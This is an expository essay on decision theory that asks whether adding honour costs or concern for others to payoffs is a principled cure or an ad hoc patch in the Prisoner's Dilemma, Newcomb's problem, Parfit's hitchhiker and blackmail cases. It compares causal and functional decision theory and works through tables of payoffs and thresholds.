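# Changing the payoffs to get cooperation: when precommitment is a principled solution and when it is an ad hoc patch

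## The problems, the proposed cure and the charge against it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory extends it to agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Both fields usually assume that a rational agent takes the option it expects to have the best result by its own standards. In a few much-discussed problems, agents who do the best they can at the moment of choice end up with less than agents who cooperate, keep their word or refuse to give in to a threat.

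Some theorists respond by changing the rule of choice, while others keep the rule and change the payoffs. The latter suppose, for instance, that an agent who breaks a promise loses honour, and that this loss is equivalent to some sum of money. Once they include the loss in the payoffs, an agent who maximises in the ordinary way will cooperate. Critics object that this replaces the original problem with an easier one, and that a theorist who can add such losses at will could reach any conclusion.

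Much of the dispute depends on the difference between two meanings of "payoff". A *material payoff* is what a player receives in money, years of freedom or another stated good, leaving out anything else the player cares about. *Utility* is a number that represents how an agent ranks outcomes, given everything the agent cares about. A person who would rather lose 50 than cheat a friend out of 50 assigns higher utility to the outcome with the lower material payoff. The two measures rank outcomes the same way only for someone who cares about nothing except the stated good, and the problems below begin with agents of that kind.

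### The Prisoner's Dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the name and the prison story. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without first seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

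| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning it gives a better result whatever the other player does. Each player can work this out from their own payoffs alone. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

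Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Either player gains 2 by switching from mutual cooperation, while a player who switches from mutual defection loses 1. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but may still be bad for everyone in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game because they saw it as a counterexample to the view that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

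Two players who are both disposed to cooperate get 3 each, compared with 1 each for two maximisers. But a cooperative disposition does not by itself benefit the player who has it, because a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0, the lowest payoff in the game. Any proposed cure therefore has to account for both players.

A second version removes that difficulty by making the players copies of each other. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each serves 1 year. If both confess, each serves 5. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. Neither cares what happens to the other. Confessing dominates again, since Twinky serves 0 years instead of 1 if her clone stays silent, and 5 instead of 10 if her clone confesses. But two people who reason identically will almost certainly choose identically, so the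 only likely results are 1 year each or 5 years each. Twinky therefore serves four years less if she is disposed to stay silent than if she is disposed to confess, because her clone shares her disposition.

### Two decision rules

Whether this gives Twinky a reason to stay silent depends on the *decision rule*, the rule that turns an agent's beliefs and utilities into a choice. *Causal decision theory* (CDT), which Schwarz describes as the most popular form of decision theory, evaluates an act by what it would cause. Twinky's silence does not cause her clone's silence, and whatever the clone does, she does better by confessing, so a follower of CDT confesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign that the other will cooperate but does not cause it.

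*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a rival theory, FDT, which evaluates an act by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave that output. The paper's analogy is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other still gives 7336. Twinky and her clone likewise run the same procedure on the same question. A follower of FDT therefore compares the outcome if both stay silent with the outcome if both confess, and she stays silent.

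FDT does not always recommend cooperation. An agent who follows it defects against a stranger whose choice has no such link to her own, just as a follower of CDT would. Both rules use the same utilities and differ only in which hypothetical situations an agent should compare.

### The predictor, the driver and the blackmailer

Robert Nozick published *Newcomb's problem* in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and can take either B alone or both. Box A is transparent and holds 1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already filled B after predicting that the agent would take only B, or left it empty after predicting that the agent would take both. If p is the probability that B is full, taking only B is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is worth more for every p, so an agent who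 follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both.

However, p differs between kinds of people. Agents disposed to take one box find it full 99 times in 100 and average 990,000, while agents disposed to take both average 11,000. Defenders of CDT accept these figures but deny that they settle which choice is rational, because on their view the problem rewards irrational people. Some also grant that a rational person would cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance, but hold that the act of taking one box is still irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this position.

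The *transparent* version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, makes the conflict starker. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put the million in B only if she expected the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both full. An agent who sees both full gains 1,000 for certain by taking both, but agents who would do so hardly ever see the million. An agent following FDT leaves the 1,000 even when the million is visible.

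*Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure in a more natural setting. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay a fare of 1,000 once they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing 1,000,000. Once she has been rescued, paying can only make her 1,000 poorer, so a follower of CDT would keep the money. She can work this out while still in the desert, so her promise to pay is a lie. The driver detects it and leaves her there.

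Suppose the driver judges honest and dishonest promises equally well. Then an agent who would pay expects to lose 10,990, mostly because of the 1 per cent chance that the driver wrongly disbelieves her. An agent who would not pay expects to lose 990,000. With these stakes, the payer does better as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent, which is barely better than chance. As Adams (1989) summarises him, Parfit concluded from cases like this that the theory of rational self-interest is indirectly self-defeating for individuals, because it is often worse for people to be disposed never to deny themselves anything.

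Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes are the same problem. In both, a benefit of 1,000,000 goes only to those who would afterwards give up 1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver in the first and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the explanation that the hitchhiker story has moral overtones, since the agent who keeps the fare betrays someone who saved her life. If so, readers who find it obvious that she should pay may already be considering something besides money and survival.

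The last problem is *blackmail*. In Schwarz's story, Stormy knows of an indiscretion of Donald's and considers demanding hush money. Suppose she would demand 10, and Donald would lose 100 if the secret came out. If he refuses and reveals what she is doing, his secret comes out and she suffers as well. Once she has made the demand, he does better to pay, since he loses 10 instead of 100. Stormy can foresee this, so she makes the demand. If she had expected him to refuse, she would not have made it, and Donald would have lost nothing.

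Someone disposed to refuse blackmail loses nothing when the disposition deters the blackmailer and 100 when it doesn't, whereas the honest hitchhiker pays 1,000 every time her disposition succeeds. The refuser does better than someone who always receives the demand and pays it, but only if fewer than one in ten blackmailers misjudge him and try anyway.

### Two senses of precommitment

An obvious remedy is for the hitchhiker to precommit to paying before the driver decides. Precommitting can mean forming a firm intention, as when the hitchhiker sincerely resolves to pay. It can also mean taking an earlier step that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it, such as signing a contract or depositing a bond. From here on, *precommitment* refers only to the second, and *intention* refers to the first.

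A precommitment changes the choice the agent faces when she reaches the city, and a follower of CDT pays because paying has become the better option. If she has only formed an intention to pay, her choice is unchanged, and keeping the money still saves her 1,000. CDT has her choose afresh at that point, so the intention doesn't affect her decision. Since she knows this about herself in the desert, it is hard to see how she could sincerely form the intention at all.

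Followers of CDT have no objection to precommitting. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would readily accept a binding arrangement to take one box in Newcomb's problem if it took effect before the prediction, because the arrangement would cause the predictor to fill the box. But they call reliance on "ad-hoc precommitments" inelegant, expensive and impractical, because precommitment takes foresight, planning and sometimes money. A traveller whose car breaks down, for example, has seldom arranged a bond beforehand.

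One way to avoid the need for foresight is to commit to everything in advance. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, invites readers to make a "generalized precommitment", on the count of three, to whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. The essay admits that this is tautological. By the distinction just drawn, it is also an intention, because counting to three neither removes an option nor attaches a penalty to one. The follower of CDT who later stands in the city therefore has the same reason to keep her money as before.

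### The honour cost

The proposed cure adds the missing incentive to the agent's own preferences. A reader states it clearly in a comment on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the origin of moral intuitions. The commenter preferred to keep standard decision theory and assume that people dislike breaking promises. The hitchhiker promises to pay. The driver, who is observant but far from omniscient, judges from her body language that she is probably sincere. In the city she pays, because breaking the promise would trouble her more than losing the fare. Schwarz makes a related proposal for blackmail and the twins.

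In numbers, start with the material payoffs at the moment of arrival, when the agent's life is already safe. Paying gives −1,000 and keeping the money gives 0. Now subtract an *honour cost* h from the utility of breaking one's word:

- utility of paying = −1,000
- utility of keeping the money = −h

She pays if h exceeds 1,000, because −1,000 is then greater than −h, and she is indifferent if h is exactly 1,000. She still follows CDT, but with different utilities. Adding or changing a term in this way before solving the problem is a *payoff modification*.

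An agent with h = 1,500 can foresee in the desert that she will pay, so her promise is honest. A driver who can tell that she will pay gives her the ride, and she ends up alive and 1,000 poorer. She never bears the honour cost because she keeps her word, but the prospect of it makes breaking her word unattractive, much as a fine deters people who never have to pay it.

The cure also requires the driver to judge h correctly. An agent with a large enough h still dies if the driver mistakes her for someone with h = 0, and an agent with h = 0 who can pass for honest gets the ride without paying. The commenter dealt with this by assuming that natural selection made people bad liars as well as reluctant to break promises, so the model needs a second assumption about human nature besides the one about honour.

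The honour cost h, like a precommitment, lowers the payoff of a later option. But the hitchhiker who posts a bond acts within the story, at a particular time and with means available to her, whereas the modeller adds h without anyone in the story doing anything to create it.

### The charge

The first complaint is that the modeller picked the number because it gives the answer. Nothing about the hitchhiker suggested that her honour was worth more than 1,000. That threshold is the fare, and if the driver had asked for 5,000, the modeller would have needed a value above 5,000. In the blackmail case, Donald refuses if giving in would hurt his pride by more than 90, because 10 plus anything over 90 is worse than 100. In Newcomb's problem, a distaste of more than 1,000 for picking up the second box would make a follower of CDT leave it behind, though it is hard to believe that anyone has such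 a distaste. The same method can also undo cooperation, since a hitchhiker who has already decided to pay would keep the fare if she had a strong enough horror of looking easy to exploit.

A modification is *ad hoc* if someone chose it to give the wanted answer in one case and it has no independent support and no consequences for other cases. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion used the term in roughly this sense, referring to the "ad-hoc assumptions needed to salvage the utility function model" and pointing out that several utility functions can explain the same actions equally well. By this argument, seeing the hitchhiker pay does not confirm the honour model, because the modeller could have explained a refusal just as easily.

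The second complaint is that the original problem remains unsolved. The puzzle was what an agent should do if she cares only about money and survival. Giving her a sense of honour produces a different agent, for whom paying in the city is the best option, so the best act no longer conflicts with the best disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by stipulating that the dollar amounts in their examples stand for the subjective utility of outcomes. The 1,000 therefore already includes whatever the agent feels about her promise, and a modeller who subtracts a further h is describing a different problem.

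A researcher could measure how much people dislike breaking promises, find that the figure is well over 1,000 for most of them, and use it to predict who will pay the driver. That would largely answer the first complaint, but it would not address the second, which concerns an agent whose h is zero by definition and who is still stranded in the desert.

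## Decide what the payoffs stand for

An agent's honour cost can be zero by definition only if the numbers in her problem already cover everything she cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares said that theirs did. Many writers are less clear when they present the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving the payoffs as dollars or years in prison and then asking the reader to treat those figures as all that the players want. A theorist who adds an honour cost and a critic who objects to it may therefore be thinking of different games with the same figures.

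### Three readings of the numbers

On the *material reading*, the 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the table are material payoffs, such as dollars. An experimenter can pay them out and anyone can check them, but no one can predict from them what a player will do without assuming something about what she wants. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, gives an example from American football, where teams gain and lose ground in yards. A team that is ahead may mind losing five yards more than it would enjoy gaining five. Yards are only a means to what the players want, so a theorist who wants to predict their play has to replace the yards with numbers that reflect how much the players value each gain or loss.

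On the *welfare reading*, the numbers measure how well things go for the player herself. Her guilt counts because it is unpleasant to feel, but harm to a friend doesn't count if she never hears about it, even if she would have given up a lot to prevent it. People who describe the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem about selfishness usually have this reading or the material one in mind.

On the *preference reading*, the payoffs are utilities that already count everything the player cares about. Lehtinen (2011) says in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that game theorists and decision theorists have always wanted payoffs to cover every factor that may motivate the players. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, warns in his chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* against treating utility as a kind of pleasure that people try to accumulate. Someone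 who gives her life for a cause may rank that outcome highest, but she doesn't do it to obtain utility.

On this reading, players can face a Prisoner's Dilemma without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than if they had not. Two aid workers could face a Prisoner's Dilemma even if each cared only about feeding a different village.

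### What the honour cost does on each reading

Suppose a player knows that the other will cooperate, and that cheating him would trouble her as much as losing 2.50. If the table lists dollars, its figures are correct, but her utility is 2.50 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so she prefers to cooperate. She is therefore not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the dollar amounts have the form of one.

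If the numbers measure welfare, they should include the effect of a bad conscience, so 5 is wrong if she would feel guilty. A principle that she would follow without feeling guilty does not belong in the numbers, although it may still decide what she does.

On the preference reading, a payoff of 5 already means that she prefers cheating a cooperator to mutual cooperation after taking her scruples into account. Subtracting 2.50 for honour would count those scruples twice. If she doesn't have that preference, the theorist should correct the table, and the game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. If she does, her honour is too weak to change the ranking, and there is no more of it to add. An honour penalty therefore can't turn defection into cooperation within a Prisoner's Dilemma, though it can show that a theorist mislabelled another game as one.

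That correction can be valuable. Rasmusen was replying to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who had objected that game theory ignores culture and that most people are not sociopaths. Rasmusen answered that if people in some culture enjoy prison, their payoffs are different and their game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. He added that this concerns how a modeller specifies the rules of the game, not how she analyses it.

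The game theorist Ken Binmore makes the same distinction between *modelling* a game and *analysing* it. As Lehtinen explains, modelling means writing down the players' options, information and payoffs, while analysing means working out what they will choose. Everything that motivates the players must be included in the modelling, and no motive may be added during the analysis. A theorist may therefore give the hitchhiker a sense of honour and then work out what she will do. But if the theorist first works out that she will keep the fare, dislikes that answer and then gives her a sense of honour, the theorist has started on a new problem.

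### Payoffs as a record of choices

Binmore also holds a stricter view, that payoffs are *revealed preferences*, which summarise what a player chooses. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) accepts that anyone who behaves consistently can be described as maximising some utility function, whether or not they have that function in mind.

In passages that Lehtinen quotes from several of Binmore's books, Binmore uses this idea to fill in the table for two players, Adam and Eve. He first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If Adam would defect, Binmore writes a larger number beside defection in that column. He fills in the other column the same way, asking what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had defected. If Adam would defect in both cases, his choice does not depend on what he knows about Eve, so he will also defect when he can only guess, and defection follows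 almost by definition. Binmore thinks it is nonsense to say that Adam defects because defecting has more utility, since it has more utility only because he would choose it.

On this view, an honour cost has little use. If Adam would cooperate on learning that Eve had cooperated, cooperation gets the larger payoff, and the game was never a Prisoner's Dilemma. If he would defect, a theorist who later subtracts h contradicts the choices recorded in the table. She also can't say that Adam cooperates because of his honour, because the payoffs only describe what he would do.

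Binmore's framework can still represent a person with scruples. *Rational Decisions* (Binmore, 2009) allows the consequences of an action to be states of mind, so having an umbrella on a wet day is a different consequence from having one on a sunny day. In the same way, getting 5 with a bad conscience could be a different consequence from getting 5 without one. To critics who call such a theory tautological, Binmore replies, "what could be better when one's aim is to find an uncontroversial framework?" He admits, however, that the theory has no place for people who change their basic preferences by adopting habits. This would exclude a traveller who trains herself to hate breaking promises.

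Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial. The hard part is finding out whether a real situation has the dilemma's payoffs, and once we know it does, little remains to argue about.

### Preferences that choices cannot define

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject the view that preferences are only summaries of behaviour, which they call behaviourism. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena comparable to the unobservable entities of physics, such as electrons.

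In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) takes the mentalist side, describing the preferences in a game as "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are total because they include everything the player considers relevant, and comparative because they rank outcomes against each other. Preferences combine with beliefs to explain choices, so choices cannot define preferences.

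His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its payoffs imply that each player prefers the other to cooperate, since a defector gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. But neither player can choose what the other does, so no choice in the game could reveal this preference. Lehtinen reports another of Hausman's examples, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy would rather she accepted than refused, but only she can choose between the two.

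Choices can also give a false picture of preferences when the chooser has false beliefs. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that an agent who prefers x to y may pick y because she does not realise that x is available. A player may cooperate because she wrongly expects to meet the same partner again and fears retaliation. A theorist who took her choice as a measure of honour would attribute to her a scruple she doesn't have.

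For these reasons, Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders confused a reasonable demand that economics be testable with a demand that economists never refer to subjective states. On his account, a player's honour can be a real part of her evaluation and can help explain why she cooperates. Theorists may therefore include it in a model, as long as they count it only once. But they need evidence about the player's beliefs as well as her behaviour, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same act.

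### Why the record cannot come from the game

Lehtinen accepts Binmore's conclusion that rational players defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma but rejects his argument for it. If a game describes a situation correctly, observers see only what the players do in equilibrium, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game, and no player can choose among all of the game's outcomes.

He illustrates this with a small game. Player 1 moves left or right, and player 2 then picks one of two outcomes. On the left, the options are A, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 4, and D, which gives them 0 and 3. On the right, they are B, which gives 3 and 2, and C, which gives 0 and 3. Player 2 would pick A on the left and C on the right. Player 1 foresees this and moves left, ending with 2. An observer who took this move as a record of player 1's preferences would conclude that he prefers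 A to B. In fact he prefers B, but he moved left because player 2 would have picked C on the right.

Binmore does not avoid the problem by asking what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move. Adam never has that knowledge when he plays, so Binmore has changed the game to analyse it. Lehtinen adds that if theorists could appeal to any hypothetical choice they liked, they could equally ask Adam to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Adam would choose mutual cooperation, but that is not an argument for cooperating either.

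Lehtinen allows that payoffs may describe what players would choose in a hypothetical situation outside the game, but he denies that this lets a theorist discover real payoffs without psychological assumptions. His objection applies to honour. If someone takes 5 dollars over 3 from an experimenter's table, her choice doesn't show how she ranks 5 dollars gained by cheating. The experimenter must already know that the cheating matters to her in order to offer her the right pair of options.

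Revealed preference also has more modest uses in games. In *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, Ray and Zhou (2000) derive conditions under which observed outcomes are consistent with a particular kind of equilibrium. According to Lehtinen, work of this type starts from the premise that preferences are unobserved, and it needs observations of how people play smaller versions of the game with some options removed.

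On his view, defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma rests on the strength of the argument from dominance, or on the assumption that the players are rational, which a theorist can make without claiming it is true by definition. So when people cooperate in an experiment, there are three possible explanations: the payoffs were wrong, the theory of how players choose was wrong, or the players were not rational. A theorist who adds an honour cost has picked the first and needs a reason to exclude the other two. Binmore himself thinks many first-time players are following a habit from everyday life, and he has further objections to fitting social preferences to such data.

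### Two honour costs and the games they make

To see what an added term does, suppose the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are in dollars and each player's utility is the dollars received minus any honour cost. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates, and assume that a player's own choice does not affect it. Cooperating earns 3p dollars on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, so defecting earns 1 + p dollars more.

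If every defection lowers the defector's payoff by h, whatever the other player does, cooperating is better when h exceeds 1 + p. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma when h is below 1, and cooperation is dominant when h is above 2.

When h is between 1 and 2, the result is the game of *Chicken*, in which each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. This happens because, before h is subtracted, defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. With h = 1.5, defecting against a cooperator gives 3.5 instead of 3, while defecting against a defector gives −0.5 instead of 0. A player with this sense of honour cheats partners she trusts to deal fairly and cooperates with those she expects to cheat her, which few people would call honourable.

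Chicken has two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates. It also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Each player's probability therefore depends on the other's honour cost, h, and the player with the stronger sense of honour cooperates less often. When both have h = 1.5, each cooperates half the time. When one has h = 1.8 and the other has h = 1.2, the first cooperates with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8.

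Rasmusen finds a similar effect in his football example. The attacking captain envies the players who catch his passes, so he loses c in utility whenever he calls a passing play. As c rises, he still passes with probability 4/15 in the mixed equilibrium, but the defence prepares for a running play more often because it knows that he is reluctant to pass. A penalty on an action can therefore change what the opponent does without making the action less frequent.

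Suppose instead that defecting lowers a player's payoff by h only when the other player cooperates. Against a defector, defecting still yields 1 and cooperating 0, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large h is. If h is above 2, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, because defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − h, which is less than the 3 from cooperating.

| Honour cost h | On every defection | Only on defecting against a cooperator |
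|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Between 1 and 2 | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Above 2 | Cooperation is dominant | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria |

With the conditional cost, a player cooperates if p is greater than 1/(h − 1). At h = 3, she must think the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. At h = 11, a probability just above one in ten is enough. A stronger sense of honour reduces the trust she needs, but she always needs some. Binmore grants that what everybody else is doing is sometimes a very good reason to do the same, and this is true for a player whose conditional honour cost is above 2.

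The two costs also lead to different outcomes when only one player has any honour. Suppose hers is 3 and her opponent's is zero. With a cost on every defection, she cooperates and he defects, so she gets nothing and he gets 5. With the conditional cost, she foresees that he will defect, so she defects too and each gets 1. Both costs fit the ordinary meaning of "honour", since some people think they must keep their word even to a cheat and others think that being cheated releases them from it. Anyone who uses a model to argue that honour produces cooperation therefore has to specify which cost they mean.

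The thresholds of 1 and 2 depend on measuring everything in dollars. In Hausman's version of the game, the payoffs only rank outcomes, and he notes that replacing a 4 with 12,468 would make no difference. A theorist could likewise replace the 5 in the table above with 100 without changing the ranking, but she would then need an honour cost above 97 to make mutual cooperation stable. If the numbers are only ranks, subtracting 2.50 from one of them is meaningless. She would instead have to state that the player ranks 3 dollars from mutual cooperation above 5 from cheating.

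A ranking like that is enough to show that cooperation is dominant, or that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But claims about p require *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, which are numbers scaled so that the player prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. Lehtinen treats payoffs this way so that a theorist can combine them with beliefs, and he presents this as a methodological choice.

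### The true Prisoner's Dilemma

If a sense of honour so easily changes the game, a reader may wonder whether people ever face a real Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky argued that the usual story is a poor illustration because it asks readers to pretend to be completely selfish, which they cannot do. Most people care somewhat about a confederate facing years in prison, so they do not prefer betraying him to mutual silence. Telling them that the numbers already represent utility does little to remove that reaction.

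His "true Prisoner's Dilemma" changes the stakes so that altruism supports defection. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. Humanity can get the substance only by working with an agent from another dimension that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each has one chance to grab an extra share, but grabbing destroys some of the substance.

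| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting saves a billion more people but loses two paperclips. The other agent feels no pain or betrayal, so sympathy for it is no reason to cooperate. In this case most readers do prefer to defect against a cooperator, even when their concern for others is fully counted. Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation, which saves two billion people, to mutual defection, which saves one billion.

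Counting dishonour in the payoffs would remove the dilemma here only if someone's scruples about cheating a maker of paperclips outweighed a billion lives. A few readers might say that theirs do, and for them the payoff table is again wrong. For everyone else, the example shows that a Prisoner's Dilemma can remain even when the payoffs include everything people care about, so hidden decency does not explain cooperation in every case. The example doesn't show how common such cases are, and the payoffs in ordinary experiments with small sums of money are much more likely to omit something people care about.

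### What to declare before adding a term

The modeller should first say whether the original numbers are amounts of a good, levels of welfare or positions in a ranking, and what they leave out. For the hitchhiker, she might say that 1,000 is a sum of money and that the table excludes feelings about promises. If the numbers already represent utility, she should remove the term she added or admit that she is replacing the problem.

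The modeller then has to state the unit of h and the event that triggers it. "Breaking one's word" is more exact than "defecting", because a player who never promised anything can defect without breaking her word. The modeller must also decide whether h still applies when the other side has cheated first, since this can determine whether mutual defection remains possible.

The model should list each player's cost separately, along with what the other players know about it. In Rasmusen's example, the envious captain has c = 1. He passes with probability 4/15 if the defence knows this, but never passes if the defence thinks c is equally likely to be 0 or 1. His preferences and the rules of football are the same in both cases.

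Finally, the modeler should settle all of these before she solves the game and leave them unchanged while she solves it. If the solution looks wrong, she may revise the model, but she should then say which fact about the players she had left out.

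## Decide whether to change the preferences or the decision rule

A modeller who has stated what her numbers represent still has to choose whether to change the agent's preferences or the decision rule. Schwarz argued for changing the preferences in his 2018 essay about Twinky and Donald, and readers on LessWrong have disputed his argument since.

### Keep the rule and change the agent

Schwarz grants that people who refuse blackmail or stay silent for a twin have an apparent advantage, and that similar situations probably came up often in our evolutionary history. But he thinks a designer can keep causal decision theory (CDT) and "tweak the agents' utility function" to produce the same behaviour. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence becomes her dominant option. If Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, refusing becomes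 his best option.

He doesn't claim this works everywhere. The agent he would build still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and he accepts this result because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

A critic on LessWrong replied that this changes the problem, since the stories already specify what the agents want. The critic argued that, similarly, a programmer whose chess program plays badly should improve its play, not redefine a winning position. The critic also pointed out that the two repairs have little in common, since one gives Twinky sympathy and the other gives Donald pride.

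Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory (FDT) has an advantage here because it is a single rule that "does not require ad-hoc adjustments for each new decision problem". The agent keeps her original utilities and asks the same question in every problem.

Schwarz replied to the critic that he meant to change the decision problem. He was thinking as an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well for itself, and who can choose the agent's preferences as well as its decision rule.

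That answer works if the engineer judges the design by the years Twinky spends in prison and uses her new utility, which includes her clone's years, only to determine what she does. In 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's blog objected that adding things to the utility function abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for judging decision theories. The objection would be right if the engineer scored Twinky by her new utility, because he could then raise her score by giving her tastes that are easy to satisfy. But he still has a standard if he counts her years in prison. Two Twinkies who care about each other and stay silent serve 1 year each instead of 5.

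The engineer's success doesn't show what a selfish Twinky should do once she is in her cell. Schwarz thinks she should confess, though he later called the twin case trickier than the others. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but he denies that this makes FDT's recommendations correct. His main example is a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1 once and has no later blackmailers to deter. He thinks it is obvious that the victim should pay.

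The commenter replied that FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer is wrong. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and the blackmailer makes the demand with probability a to someone who would pay and 1 − a to someone who would refuse. Someone who would pay loses $a on average and someone who would refuse loses $100,000(1 − a), so FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying a fallible blackmailer. But FDT still recommends accepting ruin to save a dollar when the blackmailer is sufficiently reliable, and he finds that no easier to believe.

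### One term in all four problems

A modeller can test whether her adjustments are really separate by choosing one term and using it in every problem.

She might start with h, the cost of breaking a promise. If h is above 1,000, the hitchhiker pays. But this term solves only the hitchhiker's problem. Donald has promised nothing, and if he had once promised Stormy money, the term would make him more likely to pay. The twins are in separate cells and have made no agreement, and the agent in Newcomb's problem has promised the predictor nothing.

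Concern for the other player has a wider effect. Let w be the weight Twinky gives her clone's years relative to her own. She then wants to minimise her own years plus w times her clone's.

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 + w | 10 |
| Twinky confesses | 10w | 5 + 5w |

If the clone stays silent, silence is better for Twinky when 1 + w is less than 10w, so w must be above 1/9. A little concern is enough here because one more year for Twinky saves her clone nine. If the clone confesses, silence is better only when 10 is less than 5 + 5w, so w must be above 1. Twinky then gives up five years to save her clone five, so she has to care about her clone more than about herself.

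Schwarz proposed equal concern (w = 1), which makes silence and confession equally good against a confessing clone. Silence is therefore only *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is better if the clone stays silent and no worse if she confesses. This gives a Twinky who sees any chance that her clone will stay silent enough reason to do the same, but mutual confession is still a Nash equilibrium.

When w is between 1/9 and 1, what Twinky should do depends on what she expects her clone to do. At w = 1/2, she should stay silent if she thinks her clone will stay silent with probability above 5/12. But CDT doesn't determine what she should expect. If she is inclined to stay silent, she will expect her clone to be inclined the same way, which makes silence her best choice. If she is inclined to confess, the same reasoning supports confessing, so moderate concern makes cooperation stable but leaves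 confession stable too.

An engineer who wants to minimize Twinky's own years in prison might still prefer moderate concern. With w = 1/2, Twinky confesses when she faces a stranger who is certain to confess, and serves 5 years. With w above 1, she stays silent against the same stranger and serves 10. FDT already treats the clone and the stranger differently, without anyone having to choose w.

In the blackmail problem, concern for the other person has the opposite effect. Paying moves 10 from Donald to Stormy, while refusing costs him 100 and exposes her too. If her loss from exposure is s, and Donald gives weight w to her interests, his utilities are:

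- utility of paying = −10 + 10w
- utility of refusing = −100 − ws

Paying is better by 90 + w(10 + s), so the more he cares about Stormy, the more reason he has to pay. He refuses only if w is negative enough. If she would also lose 100 from exposure, w has to be below about −0.82, which means he would give up 82 to make her lose 100.

The hitchhiker's fare moves 1,000 from her to the driver, so concern for the driver makes her pay only if w is above 1. Nothing in Newcomb's problem suggests that the predictor benefits from money left behind, so concern for the predictor has no effect.

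| Added term | Hitchhiker | Twin | Blackmail | Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost h of breaking a promise | Pays if h is above 1,000 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Concern w for the other player | Pays if w is above 1 | Silence is best against a silent twin if w is above 1/9, and against a confessing twin if w is above 1 | More reason to pay | No effect |
| Cost k of submitting to a threat | No effect | No effect | Refuses if k is above 90 | No effect |

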